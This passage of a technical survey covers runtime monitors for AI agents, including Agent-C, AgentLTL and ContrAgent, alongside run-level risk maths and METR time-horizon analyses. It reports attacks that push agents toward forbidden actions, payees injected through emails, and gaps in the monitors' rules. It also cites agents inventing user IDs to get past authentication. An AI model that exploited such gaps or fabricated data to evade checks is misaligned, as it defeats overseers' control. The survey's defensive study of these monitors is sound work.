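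*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) avoids object labels. It uses a neural network to turn each camera image, and example images of a target situation, into lists of numbers. A basic fact is true if the lists for the camera image and the target situation are close enough. This removes the detector, but the result depends on the network and the chosen threshold.

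An ordinary formula also cannot set a maximum run-level risk, because it only gives a yes or no for each run. Engineers can calculate that risk from a model of the system. *Evaluation Metrics for Object Detection for Autonomous Systems* uses a detector's confusion matrix to calculate the probability that the whole system satisfies a temporal-logic formula, much as Păsăreanu and colleagues did for TaxiNet. The result depends on the model's assumptions, including any about how errors cluster.

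Cleaveland and colleagues estimate risk from many recorded or simulated runs by calculating each run's robustness value and studying the whole distribution, including the worst values. This uses more information than the share of runs that fail. If two controllers each complete 1,000 runs without touching a wall, yes-or-no results would not distinguish them, but robustness values can show that one regularly passes within a few centimetres of a wall.

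## Specifying what an agent may do over a whole run

Whether an agent's tool call is safe often depends on what happened earlier in the run. A $5,000 transfer to a supplier is routine if the agent took the account number from the company's supplier register, but if the number came from an email that arrived that morning, the agent may be paying a fraudster. The call to the payment tool looks the same in both cases. Similarly, deleting a folder is harmless if the owner approved it but may do serious damage if nobody did.

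The table lists five kinds of rule about a run's history, with an example of each for the mail and payment agent from the first section. The figures are illustrative.

| Kind of rule | Example for the payment agent | What the monitor has to store |
|---|---|---|
| Required order | No payment without earlier approval of that payee and amount | Approvals that the agent has not yet used |
| Source of data | The account number must come from the supplier register, never from an email | Where each account number appeared |
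| Running total | At most 20,000 dollars sent and 500 customer records read per run | Two counters |
| Time limit | No payment more than 30 minutes after its approval | The time of each approval |
| Forbidden end state | The run may not end with a payment missing from the ledger | Payments without a ledger entry |

A monitor can refuse tool calls to enforce all of these rules except the last. The last rule requires the agent to write a ledger entry, and refusing calls cannot make it write one. The monitor can only remind the agent or report a violation when the run ends.

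Running totals catch harm that builds up in small steps, such as 600 payments of 40 dollars each. But the total resets with every run, so an agent that splits its work into ten runs could send 200,000 dollars. A daily limit therefore needs a total that carries over from one run to the next.

### How Agent-C checks a tool call

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, a system that checks each tool call against formal rules before the call takes effect. Its rule language has five basic statements:

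- **Forall:** every call to a given tool meets a condition.
- **Exists:** at least one call to a given tool meets a condition.
- **Before:** every call to one tool has a suitable call to another tool somewhere before it.
- **After:** every call to one tool has a suitable call to another tool somewhere after it.
- **Seq:** the run contains two given calls in a given order.

A run without payments satisfies "Before" but not "Seq", which requires both calls to happen. Rules can also compare the arguments and outputs of different calls and look up facts in a database through read-only functions. In a customer-service example, the agent may look up an order only if it has already found the customer's ID from an email address and that ID matches the order's owner. The language has no operator for sums, so a limit on money sent would need a function that reads the total from the payment system.

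Agent-C translates each rule into first-order logic, which can say "for every" and "there exists". The rule that every payment needs an earlier approval of the same payee becomes

$$\forall t\,\big(\text{tool}_t = \text{pay} \rightarrow \exists t' < t:\ \text{tool}_{t'} = \text{approve} \wedge \text{payee}_{t'} = \text{payee}_t\big)$$

where $t$ and $t'$ are positions in the trace. Checking a call takes four steps:

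1. The language model generates the name of a tool and then its arguments, one at a time. If an argument has the wrong type, such as text instead of a number, the model generates it again.
2. Agent-C adds the complete call to the trace and looks up the database facts that the rules mention.
3. Z3, a program that determines whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together, looks for a continuation of the run that would satisfy every rule.
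4. If Z3 finds one, the call goes ahead. Otherwise Agent-C discards the call and the model generates another. After a set number of failures, Agent-C adds an error message so that the model can change its approach.

The call goes ahead only if Z3 returns a positive result, so a timeout blocks it. When the agent tries to finish, Agent-C adds an end marker to the trace and repeats the check. A payment without a ledger entry would fail this second check, because no later call could add the entry.

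Agent-C can go back to the start of a single call only if it has access to the model's probabilities for each next token. Commercial providers don't fully reveal these, so Agent-C has to resend the whole prompt to their models. When Kamath and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, resending the prompt increased the model's output by 67% on retail tasks and more than doubled it on airline tasks.

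### Agent-C's results

Kamath and colleagues evaluated Agent-C on τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays a customer and the agent has to follow a written company policy. It has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. They added 17 attacks in each domain, in which the customer asks for something forbidden, such as cancelling someone else's order. They compared Agent-C with agents that had no safeguard and with two earlier systems. DynaGuard uses a second language model to judge each call against the written policy, and AgentSpec applies rules that specific events trigger.

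The table shows the retail results. Conformance is the share of ordinary tasks in which the agent kept to the policy, and utility is the share in which it also completed the task. The last column gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | Safeguard | Conformance | Utility | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 19.6% |
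| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 93.0% | 76.5% | 29.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | None | 91.9% | 71.0% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5 | Agent-C | 100% | 73.6% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policy in 93% of ordinary tasks, but nearly 30% of attacks on it succeeded. Ordinary customers rarely push an agent towards a violation, so conformance on ordinary tasks is weak evidence that an agent will resist attacks.

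On airline tasks, Agent-C again reached 100% conformance. It raised utility from 42.0% to 43.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 38.0% to 42.8% for GPT-5. With Qwen3-32B, however, AgentSpec had higher utility than Agent-C, 38.7% against 35.8%. Agent-C also increased that model's average time on an ordinary task from 333 seconds without a safeguard to 480 seconds.

Blocking calls may not raise utility. Dantas and colleagues describe another study on τ-bench in which a safeguard blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. The agents invented user IDs to get past authentication or found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues say Agent-C did better because it generates a permitted call in place of the forbidden one.

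### What "100% conformance" covers

The 100% conformance score follows from Agent-C's design. Kamath and colleagues prove that every run that ends normally satisfies the formulas, whichever model proposes the calls. The proof does not cover runs that end while a required call is still missing, which Agent-C marks as errors. A high conformance score also does not measure usefulness, since an agent that never called a tool would satisfy every "Before" and "Forall" rule.

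The score measures safety only to the extent that the formulas express the policy, and the researchers wrote those formulas themselves. The retail policy requires the agent to get an explicit "yes" from the customer before it changes an order. Agent-C's rules can refer to tool calls and database facts but not to the conversation, so the researchers gave the agent an extra tool, `action_confirmed`, to record the customer's approval. The formula requires a call to this tool. If the agent calls it without asking the customer, the run satisfies the formula but breaks the policy.

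The refund rule has a different gap. The policy requires refunds to go to the original payment method or an existing gift card, but the published formula accepts any payment method whose identifier contains "gift_card". It does not check that the card exists or belongs to the customer, though the refund tool or another rule may catch a false card.

The policy also forbids the agent from making up information or giving subjective recommendations. The agent can do either in a chat reply without calling a tool, so no rule about tool calls can prevent it. "100% conformance" therefore means only that the agent's tool calls satisfied the formulas, assuming the database facts and recorded approvals were true.

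### AgentLTL: one set of rules for scoring, blocking and training

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, use the same rules to score finished runs, block calls and train a model. The rules concern the order, arguments, results and number of tool calls. Each rule has a weight, and the compliance score of a run is

$$C = 1 - \frac{\text{total weight of the broken rules}}{\text{total weight of all rules}}$$

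In the main experiments, rules about the overall order of calls have a weight of 4, rules about the order of two calls or the number of calls have a weight of 3, and rules about choosing the right branch have a weight of 2. The arguments passed in calls count for less, so that one arithmetic mistake does not ruin the score of a run that otherwise followed the procedure.

This score can hide a serious violation, much as a per-step error rate can. In one example, the weights add up to 46.5, so a run that breaks a single rule of weight 4 still scores 0.91. If that rule required approval before payment, the company would see a good score for a run with an unapproved payment. A rule that important needs a separate pass-or-fail check.

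AgentLTL decides whether to block each proposed call by checking it against the rules that can be broken before a run ends. If the agent leaves out a required call, AgentLTL has no call to block, but the final score falls.

Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on 12 kinds of procedure, such as loops, branches and processing every item in a list. The tools did simple arithmetic and had names such as `tool_a`, so world knowledge could not help. Each model completed 360 runs in each of three settings: without blocking, with a warning after each blocked call, and with the run ending after three violations of the same rule.

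| Model | Correct answers without blocking | Compliance without blocking | Compliance with warnings | Compliance when violations end the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 32.5% | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 50.8% | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 43.3% | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55.6% | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 98.9% | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
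| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94.4% | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 82.8% | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Warnings improved compliance for five models and slightly reduced it for two. Ending the run gave three models their lowest score, because an agent that has to stop cannot make up for its mistakes.

No model reached full compliance, even with blocking. In the setting with warnings, a blocked call goes through if the agent immediately repeats it unchanged. Agents rarely did this, so much of the remaining shortfall probably came from calls they left out.

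A correct answer was poor evidence that the agent had followed the procedure. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the correct answer in 94.4% of runs but passed only 15.3% of the checks on the overall order of calls.

Elkoussy and Perez trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, using reinforcement learning on 300 examples. The compliance score made up half of the reward. On the full benchmark, average compliance rose from 0.562 to 0.775 and correct answers from 13.4% to 57.2%, while the average number of tool calls fell from about 50 to 9. With tool names that were not in the training data, correct answers rose from 23.1% to 61.5%. An average compliance of 0.775 is far from a guarantee, so a payment agent would still need a monitor that can block calls.

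AgentLTL can also express the rule that every file name, identifier and number in the agent's answer must appear in the output of some tool. Elkoussy and Perez tested this rule on questions about 16 collections of Python code. With an ordinary prompt, Qwen3.5-397B answered about half of the questions correctly, but none of its correct answers satisfied the rule. The model had apparently relied on information from its training. A refusal satisfies the rule automatically because it contains nothing to check, so this rule too needs a separate measure of usefulness.

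### Symbolic contracts

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* describes ContrAgent, a system that divides each rule into an assumption about the agent's environment and a guarantee about the agent. The assumption might be that the approval service returns valid approvals, and the guarantee that the agent never pays more than the approved amount. If something goes wrong, an operator can see whether the environment violated the assumption or the agent violated the guarantee.

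The system turns both parts into finite automata, which have a fixed number of states. Running totals would need an unlimited number of states, so the program keeps them outside the automaton. It compares each total with its limit and passes only the result, true or false, to the automaton. It handles time limits the same way, comparing the time since an earlier event with the permitted maximum.

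Suppose the contract requires approval before any refund and limits refunds to $42. If the agent has approval and proposes a $50 refund, the monitor blocks the call and returns a message that identifies the broken rule and can suggest a permitted next step. If another rule requires a confirmation message after each refund, the monitor sends the agent a reminder at the end of the session and records a failure if the agent never sends the confirmation.

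ContrAgent checks the source of data by comparing values. It treats a payee as untrusted if the payee's details appear in the output of a tool, such as an email reader, but not in the user's instructions. It blocks payments to an untrusted payee unless the payee is on the task's list of legitimate recipients. In a replay of recorded attacks on GPT-4o, this rule cut the share of successful attacks from 47.7% to 11.1%. The comparison fails if the model rewrites the details, for example by assembling an account number from two parts of an email.

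The researchers tested the system live on SOPBench, a benchmark in which agents follow standard operating procedures in seven customer-service domains. The agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash and attempted 40 tasks per domain, including some that the procedures forbid. The system builds on software from Sponsio Labs, where two of the three researchers work.

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks prevented | Extra time per task |
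|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 seconds |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 seconds |
| Contracts | 90% | 98% | 0.1 seconds |

Putting the procedure in the prompt made the agent too cautious, especially when the procedure was long. When the procedure had ten or more constraints, the agent completed 18% of permitted tasks, compared with 100% under contracts. With a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the prompt prevented 45% of forbidden tasks, while contracts prevented 98%. The weaker agent did complete fewer permitted tasks under contracts.

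As with Agent-C, these results depend on which violations the rules cover. The same contracts caught only 75.1% of recorded unsafe runs from 23 models. Giving the monitor perfect information about whether the forbidden action had succeeded raised this only to 75.4%, so most of the misses came from gaps in the rules.

### Translating a written policy into formal rules

Writing such rules takes expertise, so researchers have tried using language models to write them. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write Agent-C rules from the retail policy, a list of tools, and one example. With these rules, Qwen3-8B achieved 100% conformance and 42.1% utility on ordinary retail tasks, the same as with the handwritten rules.

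The published examples suggest that this test was too easy. One rule governs when the agent may look up a customer's details. The handwritten version requires the details to belong to the customer the agent has identified, while Claude's version accepts any customer ID once the agent has identified someone by email. A customer could therefore give their own email address and then ask for another person's details. The test included no attacks, so it could not reveal this difference. Kamath and colleagues consider both versions correct.

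Claude's version contains a second mistake. It is meant to require the agent to look up the customer before each of six kinds of order change, but it joins the six conditions with "or" instead of "and". A run without any exchanges satisfies the condition on exchanges, and therefore the whole group, even if the agent cancels an order without looking up the customer. Other rules in the set also cover these order changes, so the mistake may have had no effect.

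Published error rates come from related tasks. On the planning benchmark mentioned earlier, most translations had the wrong meaning, even though 96.1% of those by GPT-4o, a 2024 model, were grammatically valid. In temporal logic, leading models write valid formulas more than 90% of the time, but no study reviewed by Dantas and colleagues reports a rate of errors in meaning below 10% for open-ended tasks. Newer models may do better, and company policies differ from planning problems.

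ContrAgent makes errors less likely by having the language model fill in templates with conditions from a fixed list and by translating each formula back into plain English for a person to review. A reviewer would be more likely to notice that "or" should be "and" in an English sentence than in a long formula. The short test traces suggested earlier should include attacks that the rule has to stop.

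### Limiting the expected cost of a run

The rules so far sort runs into those that pass and those that fail. A constrained Markov decision process limits average harm instead. In this mathematical model, the agent is in some state $s$ and chooses an action $a$. The action earns a reward $r(s,a)$, incurs a cost $c(s,a)$ and leads to a new state with a probability that depends only on $s$ and $a$. The problem is to find the policy $\pi$, a way of choosing actions, that earns the most while keeping the expected total cost of a run within a limit $d$:

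$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_t c(s_t,a_t)\right] \le d$$

Costs might be the dollars lost to fraud or the number of private records exposed. The state has to include any history that affects the costs. If only unapproved payments have a cost, for example, the state must record which payments have approval. Engineers can do this by adding the monitor's memory to the state.

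An average says nothing about how the cost is spread over runs. Suppose Agent A costs 1 unit in every run, while Agent B costs 100 units in 1% of runs and nothing in the rest. Both have an expected cost of 1, but other limits tell them apart:

| Limit | Agent A: 1 unit in every run | Agent B: 100 units in 1% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of at most 1 | Meets it | Meets it |
| At most 5% of runs cost anything | Breaks it (100% of runs do) | Meets it (1% do) |
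| At most 0.1% of runs cost more than 10 | Meets it (none do) | Breaks it (1% do) |
| No run costs more than 1 | Meets it | Breaks it |

The second and third rows both limit risk over a whole run, but they favour different agents because they define a violation differently. A company may not mind Agent A's losses if a unit is one dollar, but may find both agents unacceptable if a unit is one person's medical record.

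A limit on expected cost does restrict large losses to some extent. If costs are never negative, Markov's inequality gives

$$P(\text{cost} \ge x) \le \frac{d}{x}$$

With $d = 1$, at most 1% of runs can cost 100 units or more, and at most 0.1% can cost 1,000 or more. Agent B is exactly at the 1% bound.

Optimising under such a limit can produce an agent like B. Suppose an agent can handle a task carefully, for a reward of 5 and no cost, or quickly, for a reward of 6 and a cost of 100. If the expected cost limit is 1, the best policy is to work quickly in a random 1% of runs and carefully in the rest. This raises the average reward from 5 to 5.01 and brings the expected cost up to the limit.

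The same mathematics can express a limit on run-level risk. If the first violation in a run has a cost of 1 and later ones have a cost of 0, the expected cost equals the probability of at least one violation. Setting $d$ to zero then requires that probability to be zero.

For a language-model agent, nobody knows the probabilities that the model requires. Developers can instead train the agent on its reward minus a penalty for each unit of cost, and raise the penalty while the average cost is above the limit. But they have to estimate that average from sample runs, and there is a 37% chance that 100 runs of Agent B will all show no cost.

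A limit on every run is easier to enforce, because a monitor can keep a running total and block any call that would push the total over the limit. This works only if the cost of a call is known in advance, as it is for a payment but not for the damage from a leaked file. A limit on every run is therefore the safest choice for irreversible actions with a known cost. A limit on expected cost suits small losses that a company can absorb, and a limit on run-level risk suits violations that can't be reliably blocked but must remain rare.

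| Requirement | Example | What it tolerates | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error budget | At most two malformed calls in any 50 | Scattered errors, up to the limit in each window | Harmful sequences of correct calls; differences in how serious the errors are |
| Run-level rule | No payment without earlier approval of that payee and amount | Anything the rule does not forbid, including failed tasks | False entries in the trace; harm that appears only in text; harm spread over several runs |
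| Limit on expected cost | An average loss of at most 1 unit per run | Frequent small losses or rare large ones, if the average stays within the limit | How losses are spread over runs; harm to which nobody has assigned a cost |

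## Why a per-step score does not give the risk of a whole run

To set a limit on run-level risk, developers have to estimate that risk, and the figure they often have is an error rate per step. An agent that gets 99.9% of its steps right sounds reliable. But if its errors are independent, the share of 1,000-step runs without any error is only

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

For 99% of those runs to be free of errors, the agent could make only about one error in 100,000 steps.

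This calculation treats every step of every task as equally risky and assumes that the agent never repairs a mistake. Neither is usually true, so the result can be too pessimistic or too optimistic.

### Differences between tasks

Suppose half of an agent's tasks carry no risk and the other half carry a 2% risk of error at each step. The average is 1% per step, which suggests that 0.99 to the power 100, or 37%, of 100-step runs are free of errors. The correct figure is 57%:

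$$0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.98^{100} \approx 0.57$$

The difference grows with the length of the run. At 1,000 steps, half of all runs are still free of errors, while the calculation from the average gives 0.004%.

The average error rate is misleading because all the errors fall in the risky half, where many occur in runs that already contain one. The chance of an error-free run, $(1-p)^n$, is a convex function of $p$, so its average over many tasks is never lower than its value at the average $p$. If errors are independent within each task and all runs are equally long, a calculation from the average $p$ may therefore overstate the risk but never understate it.

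Someone who gives the agent only risky tasks will still see errors in 87% of runs. Real differences between tasks can be large. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex inference coding tasks.

Mixing tasks also makes the failure rate appear to fall during a run, even though no task becomes safer. In the example, 1% of runs go wrong at the first step. After 100 steps, all the safe runs are still error-free, but only 13% of the risky ones are. Risky tasks now make up 12% of the error-free runs, so the chance that one of these runs goes wrong at the next step is 0.23%, down from 1%.

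### Recovery, rising rates and chains of errors

Suppose an agent makes an error on 1% of steps but repairs nine errors out of ten before they matter. Then 90% of 100-step runs end without an unrepaired error, compared with 37% if the agent repairs none.

Agents have become better at recovering from mistakes. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) examined random samples of failed runs for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. GPT-4 kept repeating a failed action in 12 of 31 runs, while the later model o1 did so in 2 of 32. However, o1 gave up too early in 16 runs, compared with 8 for GPT-4. The samples are small, and o1's failures came from harder tasks. An agent also cannot repair an irreversible step, such as a completed payment, which limits how much recovery can improve safety.

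If the failure rate rises during a run, a short test underestimates the risk of a longer one. Suppose developers test an agent on very short runs and measure an error rate of 0.1% per step. If the rate then climbs by 0.01 percentage points with each step, it reaches only about 1.1% at step 100. But 55% of 100-step runs would be free of errors, compared with 90% if the rate had stayed at 0.1%.

Errors can also trigger other errors, much as a detector's misses cluster across frames. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of an error after a correct step and a 50% chance after a wrong one. The share of 100-step runs with no errors is still 37%, because the first error is no more likely than if every step had a 1% chance. But the chance of five or more errors rises from 0.3% to 13%, so a run is about 40 times more likely to violate a requirement that allows up to four errors.

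### From errors to harm

Most errors harm nobody. Let $s$ be the share of errors that violate the safety requirement. If errors are independent, the run-level risk over $n$ steps is

$$1-(1-ps)^n$$

The mail agent from the first section makes an error on 1% of its tool calls, so 39% of its 50-call tasks contain an error. If one error in 200 is an unapproved payment, 0.25% of tasks contain one, which is 25 times the illustrative limit of 1 in 10,000 tasks. An agent whose errors were all misspelled subject lines could have the same per-step score without posing this risk.

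A more capable agent can have a better per-step score and still do more harm. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that persistence helps models solve hard problems but also gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions. During limited internal use of a long-running model, OpenAI saw new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had not revealed, and suspended access.

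### What a time horizon measures

The best-known measure of how agents cope with longer tasks is METR's time horizon. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person needs. Kwa and colleagues measured it in four steps:

1. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, that take people between one second and 30 hours.
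2. They paid professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averaged the times of the successful attempts. For some tasks they relied on estimates.
3. They ran each agent about eight times on each task.
4. They fitted a curve to the agent's success rate at each task length.

The curve has the form

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the human time, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls. The 80% horizon is $h$ divided by $4^{1/\beta}$. If $\beta$ is 1, it is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

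In 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) fitted the same type of curve to newer METR data. The table gives the 50% horizons from these fits and 80% horizons calculated from the fitted slopes.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.6 hours | 55 minutes | 4.0 |
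| GPT-5 | 4.0 hours | 42 minutes | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 7.8 hours | 63 minutes | 7.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.1 hours | 68 minutes | 9.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 17.2 hours | 129 minutes | 8.0 |

The longest time horizons are very uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The interval is wide because few tasks were long enough to challenge the model. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with this set of tasks. The estimates of how long the tasks take people are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates that a systematic error in these estimates, as large as the typical difference between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

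These tasks are too easy for newer models, so METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses a revised set. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that models remain weaker at judgement than at coding.

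The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon may be even larger in everyday work. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated horizons with OpenAI's internal data, and the results imply an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes. If both figures describe the same systems, the 50% horizon is 10 to 20 times as long as the 80% horizon.

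A time horizon measures task completion, not safety. METR counts a run as a failure if the agent does not complete the task, even if the agent gives up harmlessly. A run can also succeed while breaking a rule, as in the runs where DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer without following the procedure. METR would treat 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, but for a company whose agent processes 1,000 invoices, the risk of a wrong payment adds up across all of them.

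### Ord's half-life

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation of METR's results. An agent might have the same chance of failing in each minute of human work, however much of the task it has already done. Its success rate would then halve with every additional $h$ minutes, like the amount of a radioactive substance:

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

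Doubling the length of a task would square the success rate, so an agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. The 80% horizon would be $\ln 0.8/\ln 0.5 = 0.32$ times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon would be about a seventieth of the 50% horizon.

A constant failure rate would arise if long tasks consisted of many subtasks and failing any one of them ruined the whole task. Ord took the good fit as a sign that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. A constant rate predicts a ratio of about three between these horizons, and Ord considered the observed ratio of about four within the margin of error. But METR's ratios for other models were four to six, and later ones have been larger, so all of them are above the prediction.

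Ord accepted in February 2026 that the rate was probably not constant. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* relies on a new analysis that fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/c)^{\kappa}}$$

Here $c$ sets the time scale and $\kappa$ the shape. If $\kappa$ is 1, the failure rate is constant. If it is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on, and if it is above 1, the rate rises. The estimates of $\kappa$ were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. A $\kappa$ of 0.6 makes the 80% horizon 6.6 times shorter than the 50% horizon, which is much closer to what METR measured.

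This curve predicts more success than a constant rate does on tasks longer than the 50% horizon, and less on shorter ones. The difference is greatest at the high success rates that safety requires. For an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, a constant rate gives a 99% horizon of almost nine minutes, while a Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6 gives about 31 seconds.

METR's type of curve fits the data about as well as the Weibull curve, but Ord notes that its 99% horizons are 20 times longer. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, mostly very short ones, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. So nobody can use these curves to show that an agent meets a limit such as 1 failure in 10,000 runs.

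### Why the curve cannot show what happens within a task

As the earlier example showed, a mixture of safe and risky tasks can produce a falling failure rate even if the rate within each task is constant. Ord concluded that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on, but the curve combines many tasks, so the mixture could explain the falling rate. Ord had warned of this in a 2025 footnote.

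METR's data contain large differences between tasks of similar length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, looked at how often repeated runs of one agent on one task all succeeded or all failed. If success depended only on the agent and how long the task takes a human, this would happen in about 60% of sets of runs, but it happened in 83%. They also found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes.

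Zhao's paper, from November 2026, works out what the curve can and cannot reveal. It assumes that an agent completes task $i$, of length $t$, with probability

$$p_i = e^{-Z_i\,(t/c)^{k}}$$

$Z_i$ is the task's difficulty, which varies from task to task, and $k$ describes how the failure rate changes within each task. Ord's $\kappa$ is also a shape parameter, but it describes the curve for all tasks together.

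Zhao proves that a combined Weibull curve with shape $\kappa$ can come from any $k$ of at least $\kappa$. With METR's type of curve, $k$ can be any value of at least $\beta$. An estimate of 0.6 therefore rules out only values of $k$ below 0.6. The failure rate within each task might fall, stay constant or rise, and more data of the same kind would not show which. In one simulation, Zhao kept the rate within every task constant and still obtained a combined shape of 0.53.

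### How repeated runs can reveal it

Running the agent twice on the same task provides the missing information. If the two runs are independent, both succeed with probability $p_i^2$. Squaring doubles the exponent:

$$p_i^2 = e^{-2Z_i\,(t/c)^k} = e^{-Z_i\,(2^{1/k}\,t/c)^k}$$

The right-hand side is the chance of completing a single task that is equally difficult but $2^{1/k}$ times as long. Succeeding twice at one-hour tasks is therefore as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task if $k$ is 1, or at a task of about 85 minutes if $k$ is 2. Researchers can estimate $k$ by comparing the curve for double successes with the curve for single successes.

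The three agents in the table have the same ordinary curve, with a 50% horizon of one hour and $\beta = 0.8$. The last column shows the effect of doubling the length of a task on which the agent succeeds half the time.

| Failure rate within a task | Success on one-hour tasks | Both of two runs succeed | Success on a particular 50% task after doubling its length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls ($k=0.8$) | 50% | 33% | 30% |
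| Constant ($k=1$) | 50% | 36% | 25% |
| Rises ($k=2$) | 50% | 43% | 6% |

More double successes are a bad sign for the long task. If the overall success rate is the same, they mean that the agent's results depend more on which task it gets. More of the decline on the ordinary curve then comes from mixing tasks, and the decline within each task could be steeper.

Published summaries of METR's data are too coarse for this comparison. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks near GPT-5's 50% horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If the true success rates for these groups were 100%, 0% and 50%, two runs of the same task would both succeed 42% of the time, which suggests a rising rate. But METR makes only about six runs per task, too few to rule out true rates of 90%,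 10% and 50%. Those rates would give 36%, which fits a constant rate.

Zhao avoids this problem by counting pairs of runs. If four of six runs succeed, both runs succeed in 6 of the 15 possible pairs, or 40%. Averaged over many tasks, this percentage is an unbiased estimate of the chance that two runs both succeed, if the runs are independent.

### What METR's repeated runs show

Zhao analysed two public releases of METR's data, with 170 and 228 tasks, and estimated $1/k$ for each model. The failure rate falls as a task goes on if $1/k$ is above 1, and rises if it is below 1.

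No model's 95% interval was entirely above 1 in any of the main analyses, so the repeated runs give no evidence that rates fall within tasks. In the basic analysis of the older release, the intervals of all five leading models, including o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, were entirely below 1. This remained true when Zhao compared only runs from different batches, to exclude faults that affect all runs launched together. Those estimates correspond to values of $k$ between 2.3 and 4.1. But in four of the twelve versions of the analysis that used all pairs of runs, only three or four of the five models had intervals entirely below 1. For example, leaving out tasks longer than four hours reduced the number to three.

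The results from the newer release are less consistent. In the basic analysis, nine of the ten leading models had intervals below 1. With pairs from different batches, Zhao could test only five models, and three had intervals below 1. When Zhao used only tasks that people had completed while being timed, none of the ten did.

Even the stronger results depend on assumptions that the data cannot confirm:

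- **Independent runs.** If something other than the task makes runs succeed or fail together, the failure rate seems to rise more than it does. Comparing different batches removes only part of this problem.
- **The same mix of difficulty at every length.** If long tasks are also more varied in difficulty than short ones, the comparison can go wrong in either direction.
- **A smooth curve.** Zhao's method assumes METR's type of curve, but Nguyen and Fithian found a nearly flat stretch between two and 30 minutes. Leaving out tasks under eight minutes made little difference to Zhao's results, but this removes only part of the flat stretch.
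- **Long tasks as extended short ones.** The method treats a one-hour task as if it were the first hour of a longer task of the same difficulty. METR never tested the same task at several lengths.

The exact shape matters less. Zhao can still test whether the average failure rate falls within a task, even without the Weibull formula. If the rate falls, the curve for double successes would lie at least as far away as a doubling of task length.

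Given the last assumption in the list, $k$ could be above 1 either because errors build up as the agent works or because tasks get harder for AI faster than they get longer for people. To tell which, researchers would need to run agents repeatedly on shorter and longer versions of the same task.

### Which position is right

Ord's later position is right about the combined curve. Whatever the cause, an operator who gives an agent new tasks from the same mix can expect its success rate to fall more slowly on long tasks than a half-life model predicts. The 99% horizons are still very short and uncertain, and they matter more for safety than the headline figure.

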